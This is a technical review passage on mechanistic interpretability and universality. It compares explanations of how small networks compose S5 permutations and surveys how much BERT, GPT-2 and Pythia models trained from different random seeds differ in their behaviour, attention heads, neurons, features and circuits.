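Stander and colleagues had better arguments against the matrix account. Apart from the sign representation, they found no evidence that the networks store representation matrices or multiply them. The matrix account also does not explain why neurons are constant on cosets, since most weighted sums of matrix entries are not. The output weights of neurons that tested for the same coset had an average correlation of 0.81. The average was about zero for neurons whose subgroups were merely related, even though these neurons often shared a representation.

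They also showed why their own account predicts much of what Chughtai and colleagues had measured. A function that is constant on cosets can contain only certain representations, so neurons that follow cosets will appear to mainly use those representations. A network that counts shared cosets would also produce the same logits, up to a constant, as one that multiplies standard matrices and takes the trace. The trace of a standard matrix is the number of elements that the permutation leaves in place, minus one, so a candidate's trace score is the number of elements that it and the right answer send to the same place, minus one. Each of these elements corresponds to a coset that contains both permutations, such as "sends 5 to 1".

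The coset account is also incomplete. A function that is constant on cosets usually mixes several representations, but each neuron uses only one, and Stander and colleagues could not explain why. Wu and colleagues add that the account doesn't determine which numbers a neuron should assign to the cosets. If the numbers are poorly chosen, many mismatched pairs would also sum to nearly zero.

### Vectors that the permutations rearrange

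Wu and colleagues found a structure in the weights that accounts for both sets of observations. In the triangle representation of S3, the matrices move the three corners among themselves just as the permutations move 1, 2 and 3. The standard representation of S5 does the same with its five evenly spaced vectors. Each neuron uses two vectors from such a set, b and b′, and a direction a that it shares with the other neurons in its circuit. For a left permutation x and a right permutation y,

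pre-activation = b · ρ(x)a − a · ρ(y)b′

The first term is the position along a of the vector that x sends to b. The second is the position of the vector that y sends b′ to. If b is vector 1, b′ is vector 5 and the five positions are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, this is the neuron that tests whether the product sends 5 to 1. It is constant on cosets because it depends only on where vectors are sent, and it uses a single representation because each term is a weighted sum of that representation's matrix entries. Wu and colleagues proved that any function with both properties must have this form.

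A complete circuit has at least one neuron for each of the 25 pairs of vectors. With the positions above, the formula for the whole circuit gives the right answer the highest logit. A candidate that differs only by an extra swap of 1 and 2 between the two permutations has a logit 2 lower, and one that differs only by an extra swap of 1 and 5 there has a logit 8 lower. The trace would be the same for both of these candidates, and so would the number of shared cosets. Both earlier accounts therefore identify the right answer but only approximate the logits of this circuit.

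To test their explanation, Wu and colleagues turned it into proofs of accuracy. A program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. Because this network treats all pairs of inputs alike, a single run gives the gap between its correct logit and the highest wrong one. For each pair, the program calculates how far the real network's logits could be from the idealised ones. If that distance is smaller than the gap, the real network must answer correctly. The share of pairs that meet this condition is a guaranteed minimum for the real network's accuracy.

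A good explanation should give a high guarantee in less time than it takes to try every pair. For 100 S5 networks, the proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair. They guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. The guarantee was 0% for about half, although these networks also answer almost every pair correctly. A similar program based on cosets alone guaranteed 0% for every network. That doesn't refute the coset account, since Wu and colleagues had to decide how to turn an informal explanation into a bound and may have been too pessimistic.

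Wu and colleagues found that 45 of the 100 networks differed from the circuit they had described. Some did not use the same direction a in all neurons. These networks tended to have higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a poorer solution. Others lacked neurons for some pairs of vectors, and Wu and colleagues suspect that these networks approximate the full sum. All 100 networks still had neurons that followed cosets and used single representations, so both earlier accounts would have described them all in the same way.

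### What changes with the seed

Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 S5 networks that differed only in their random seed. Most learned two representations, typically sign and standard, but some learned more. A minority learned the other four-dimensional representation or one of the two five-dimensional ones, and none learned the six-dimensional one. The networks consistently learned the sign representation first, but they did not always learn the others in order of size. Stander and colleagues found similar variation in which subgroups the networks used. Every network had a few sign neurons and at least a few that tested where single elements go, but many also used other subgroups, sometimes in only one or two neurons.

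This contradicts strong universality whichever account is right. It supports weak universality, since S5 has only six useful irreducible representations and a network could have failed to fit any of them. Networks don't learn the six equally often. Wu and colleagues point out that the standard representation permutes a set of 5 vectors, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons. The other four-dimensional representation needs at least 10 vectors and 100 neurons, which would explain why networks learn it less often. By the same calculation, the six-dimensional representation would need 400 neurons, but these networks have 128.

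How much two networks differ depends partly on the account used to describe them. Stander and colleagues found circuits based on the symmetries of a pentagon that used one representation in some runs and another in others. These are different circuits under the matrix account but the same circuit under the coset account. Wu and colleagues may have found a deeper difference. Their 100 networks had the same design and training pairs, but only about half had the regular circuit. It is unclear whether the irregular networks use a different algorithm or an untidy version of the same one, because no one has worked out how they reach their answers.

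Recent theory explains part of this variation. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended their work on modular addition to all finite groups. They proved that, from almost every random starting point, training drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation (and its complex conjugate, if different). They also proved that each neuron ends up reading its representation's matrices through a single pair of vectors, as in Wu and colleagues' circuit. The theorem doesn't require these vectors to belong to a finite set that the permutations rearrange, so it doesn't explain the cosets.

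The proof covers networks that square their pre-activations, train on every pair of inputs and start with very small logits. For groups in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter, and under simplified starting conditions, He and colleagues also proved that the same lottery as in modular addition determines which representation a neuron learns. For other groups they have only experiments, in which neurons more often learned representations with larger matrices. But the S5 networks of Chughtai and colleagues never learned the representation with the largest matrices. The theory therefore doesn't yet predict which representations a network with ReLU neurons and limited training data will learn.

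## Language models that differ only in their random seed

Researchers can fully explain how small arithmetic networks work, but not how language models do, so the evidence from language models is less direct. Researchers train several models that differ only in their random seed, then compare either the models' answers to unfamiliar sentences or particular parts of their internals.

### One hundred copies of BERT

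*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) studied natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (implies that it is true), contradicts it, or does neither. The training examples came from MNLI, a large collection of such pairs. For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me".

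The researchers started from BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on a large body of text, and added a classifier, a final layer that chooses one of the three answers. They then fine-tuned 100 copies of this model separately on MNLI, which means that they continued each copy's training on the new task. The copies started from the same BERT weights and differed only in the classifier's initial weights and the order of the training examples.

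The 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on 9,815 new MNLI examples. On average, two copies gave the same answer on 93.1% of the examples. All the copies were right on 6,526 examples, and all were wrong on 526.

McCoy and colleagues then gave the copies an out-of-distribution test called HANS, which contains sentence pairs that defeat common shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis also appear in the premise. It fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". HANS merges "contradiction" and "neither" into one answer, so guessing would score 50%. These are the results on pairs where the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer:

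| Type of pair | Premise | Hypothesis | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
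| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

A copy that scored 0% took the word-overlap shortcut every time. Accuracy on passives hardly varied, because almost every copy failed on almost every pair. Accuracy also varied little, from 93% to 98%, on pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer, so the high scorers were not simply answering "non-entailment" more often on all pairs. All 100 copies learned the shortcut to some degree, and the seed affected how often they overrode it.

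McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many local minima, which are settings of the weights that no small change can improve. If training is equally likely to reach many of these, the initial weights and the order of the examples determine where it ends. The shortcut gives the wrong answer on few MNLI pairs, so training does little to correct a copy that uses it.

The copies give different answers, so they must compute different functions, but the experiment measured only their behaviour and did not identify the mechanism behind the difference. One copy might represent grammar better than another, or it might only need stronger evidence before it answers "entailment".

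### Separate regions of the loss surface

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for a difference in the weights of the same MNLI models. They treated each model as a point in the space of all possible weight settings, with the loss as the height of a surface above that space. They then moved in a straight line from one model, A, to another, B:

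weights = α × (weights of A) + (1 − α) × (weights of B)

At α = ½, every weight is the average of its values in the two models. The models have *linear mode connectivity* if the loss along the line between them never rises above its level at the two ends. Otherwise, a loss barrier separates them.

Juneja and colleagues compared the five copies that did best on the word-overlap part of HANS with the five that did worst. Copies within each group were well connected, but barriers in the MNLI loss tended to separate the two groups. They then sorted models into two clusters using only the barriers. A model's position relative to the clusters predicted its word-overlap score much better than the sharpness of the loss surface around it did.

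Models in the cluster that relied less on word overlap were not simply better, because they tended to rely more on a different shortcut, which treats any complete phrase inside the premise as true. This shortcut fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which does not entail "The artist slept". It requires some grasp of sentence structure, unlike the word-overlap shortcut, which needs only an unordered set of words. The division between the clusters was also gradual, since models near the edge of one cluster behaved more like those in the other.

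Juneja and colleagues found similar clusters in models they had fine-tuned to recognise paraphrased questions. Some models near the boundary changed clusters late in training, but those closer to the centre of a cluster became more firmly settled in it. Longer training would therefore not necessarily bring all the models into the same cluster.

A barrier doesn't by itself prove that two networks use different mechanisms. The XOR network that counts ones and the version with its two neurons swapped are the same network in a different order. Averaging their weights gives

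output = −ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − ½)

For the input (1, 0), this produces −½ instead of 1. There is a barrier between the two networks even though they compute the same thing in the same way. This explanation is less likely for the BERT copies, because they all started from the same pretrained weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that models fine-tuned from a common starting point do not differ by such reorderings.

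To locate the difference more precisely, Brown and colleagues took the ten best and ten worst copies on the word-overlap test and joined the early layers of one copy to the later layers of another, with nothing added to translate between them. The combined models did almost as well on MNLI when the join came early. Once more than three-quarters of the layers came from the first copy, accuracy fell significantly if the two copies came from different groups, but hardly at all if they came from the same group. The copies therefore seem to share most of their early processing and diverge in the last few layers. This is evidence of an internal difference, but it doesn't identify the features or circuits responsible. Choosing copies from the two extremes also makes the split look cleaner than it would across all 100.

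### Chance, model size and training data

Some differences in score between runs are due only to luck with the test examples. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained an image classifier 60,000 times from different seeds and split the test images in half. The quarter of runs that scored best on the first half did only 0.02% better than average on the second.

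This kind of luck could explain part of the 1.2-point spread on MNLI, although Juneja and colleagues found that MNLI performance also differed between their two clusters. The 66-point spread on HANS is far too large to be explained by luck. Jordan found that genuine differences between runs appear when the test examples come from a different source than the training examples.

Larger models don't necessarily vary less. Jordan found little genuine variation between fine-tuned copies of BERT-base, the version McCoy and colleagues used, but significant variation between copies of the larger BERT-large. These measurements used ordinary test data, not tests for shortcuts. Fine-tuning BERT-large is known to be unstable, so the difference may be due more to the training method than to size.

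McCoy and colleagues proposed two ways to make models more consistent, but tested neither. One was to train on data that covers more kinds of sentence, so that there are fewer local minima where the model doesn't account for one of those kinds. The other was to build stronger inductive biases into the model's design.

### Attention heads

The BERT copies shared most of their initial weights, and McCoy and colleagues suspected that models trained entirely from scratch might vary more. Bali and colleagues trained such models in 26 designs. They used 50 seeds for each design with two, four or eight layers, and five seeds for each 12-layer design. The 12-layer models had the same structure as GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019.

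To compare attention heads from two models, the researchers gave both models the same 100 prompts and calculated the cosine similarity of the heads' attention patterns. This score is 1 if the patterns are identical and 0 if the heads never attend to the same positions. They matched each head with the most similar head in the same layer of the other model, then averaged these scores over all the other seeds.

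In a model with eight layers and eight heads per layer, the average score was about 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. Scores dropped more in the middle layers of deeper models. Scores also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, so they measure agreement on a particular set of prompts rather than a fixed property of the heads.

A score of 0.70 indicates less agreement than it may seem to, because attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated heads usually score above 0, and because each score comes from the best of eight candidates. The score can also understate similarity, since two heads can attend to different positions and still pass on similar information. The unstable heads seem to be useful. In later layers, they tended to matter more to the model's predictions than stable heads did, although the correlations were weak.

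Bali and colleagues found more agreement in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. They suggest this explains how models with different heads can produce similar predictions. But they measured the residual stream with a different similarity score, one that ignores rotations, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

Some kinds of attention head appear reliably across seeds, though their location varies. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. He used nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At all four sizes, these heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens, and developed along very similar paths across seeds.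 Their positions varied considerably more. Trott identified the heads only by their attention patterns, so they may not have the same effect in every model. With that reservation, the result fits weak universality, since the models learn the same kind of component in different places.

### Neurons and features

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, compared individual neurons in five GPT-2 small models trained from different seeds. They recorded the neurons' activity on five million tokens of text and, for each neuron, found the neuron in another model whose activity correlated best with its own. As a baseline, they repeated the search after randomly rotating the other model's activity, which mixes its neurons together. They called a neuron *universal* if its best correlation exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5.

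By 300,000 training steps, 5.71% of neurons met this standard, up from 4.74% at 100,000 steps. The share depends heavily on the cut-off. It was 11.33% with a cut-off of 0.4 and 2.41% with 0.6. More than 80% of the universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at the next.

When Nandan and colleagues set the universal neurons to zero, the models' predictions changed substantially, and much of this effect came from universal neurons in the first layer. Setting all the other neurons to zero made little difference. This is surprising, since the others make up about 94% of the total, and the result needs replication.

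Two models can spread the same feature over their neurons differently, so the low share of universal neurons does not mean that 94% of what the models learn is unique to one seed. To get around this problem, researchers use sparse autoencoders, which learn a set of directions in a model's internal activity and rebuild that activity from a few directions at a time. Ideally, each direction corresponds to one feature.

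McCann used this kind of tool in the rotation experiment on nine seeds of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. After rotation, a dictionary from one seed accounted for 85% to 99% of the variance in another seed's activity. McCann concluded that the models compute the same function in rotated coordinates.

However, good reconstruction is weak evidence that the features match. In a much smaller model that McCann trained on sequences of brackets, the dictionary accounted for 98% to 99% of the variance in the rotated activity of other seeds, but also for 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise with the same average and the same correlations between coordinates. A rotation could therefore score well by aligning the overall shape of the activity without aligning individual features.

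McCann found much less agreement with stricter tests. If two models share a feature, it should respond to the same pieces of text in both. For the Pythia models, the average correlation between a feature's responses in the two models was close to zero before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after, depending on the layer. Between 15% and 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5.

In the bracket models, McCann also tested whether the effect of removing a component from one model predicted the effect of removing its counterpart from another. The correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69, well below the standard of 0.99 McCann had set in advance. The weights did not match closely either, even after a search over reorderings, rescalings and rotations. A rotation explains much of the apparent difference between seeds, but that doesn't show that the models share the same features and circuits.

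### Circuits

Using the same family of five GPT-2-type models as Nandan and colleagues, He and colleagues compared circuits for completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Interpretability researchers call this task *indirect object identification*. The correct answer is the name that appears only once, and each model got at least 98.9% of the answers right.

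For each prompt, He and colleagues made a second one that repeated the other name, which changed the answer. They copied the output of a set of attention heads at the last token from the second prompt into the first. If the model then preferred the second prompt's answer, those heads carried the information that determined the answer. They counted a set as sufficient if the model switched in this way more than 90% of the time, and measured the size of the smallest sufficient set.

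Each of the five models needed exactly two heads, and only one of the 10,296 possible pairs in each model was sufficient. OpenAI's original GPT-2 small needed three heads, but it was trained with a different recipe, so this isn't a difference between seeds. When He and colleagues raised the cut-off to 95%, some of the five models needed two heads and others needed three. In one model, the number went from two to three and back to two during the second half of training, so the difference between seeds was no larger than the changes within a single run.

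These models match each other more closely than the 30 recurrent networks that He and colleagues trained to track odd and even counts, whose smallest sufficient sets ranged from two to four of the six internal units. But equal size does not prove that the circuits match, because the two heads in one model may use different information from the two heads in another. The test also covers only what heads pass on at the last token, not the earlier steps that feed into them.

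He and colleagues could test every pair of heads, but most circuit-finding methods have too many combinations to test them all and can return several different circuits for a single network.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for different circuits in GPT-2 that do the same task. A circuit here is a small set of connections that can do the task with all other connections switched off. After finding one circuit, their method repeats the search with a penalty for reusing its connections. On indirect object identification, the method found one circuit with 1,158 connections and another with 1,289. Both were 100% accurate, but they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all the connections in either circuit. Two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46.

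Chen and colleagues also found a circuit with only three connections, and they could still find good circuits after removing any one of the three. They concluded that a network can contain many mechanisms for the same task. Alternatively, because the search can switch about 32,500 connections on or off, it may find some combinations that can do the task but that the intact network does not rely on. The task is also easy to pass, because a circuit only has to rank one name above another.

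This result doesn't contradict He and colleagues' finding of a single sufficient pair of heads in each model they examined, because the two studies used different tests. He and colleagues left the rest of the network running and tested which heads could change its answer, whereas Chen and colleagues switched off everything outside the circuit and tested whether the circuit could work alone.

Repeated searches of the same model can find different circuits, even when nobody is trying to make them differ. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their search on the same Pythia model under the same conditions, but with newly generated sequences, the circuits shared between 39% and 80% of their connections on average. The overlap was lowest in the largest model, which had 1.4 billion parameters. If circuits from two seeds of that model overlapped by 39%, they would differ no more than circuits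 from repeated searches of a single network.
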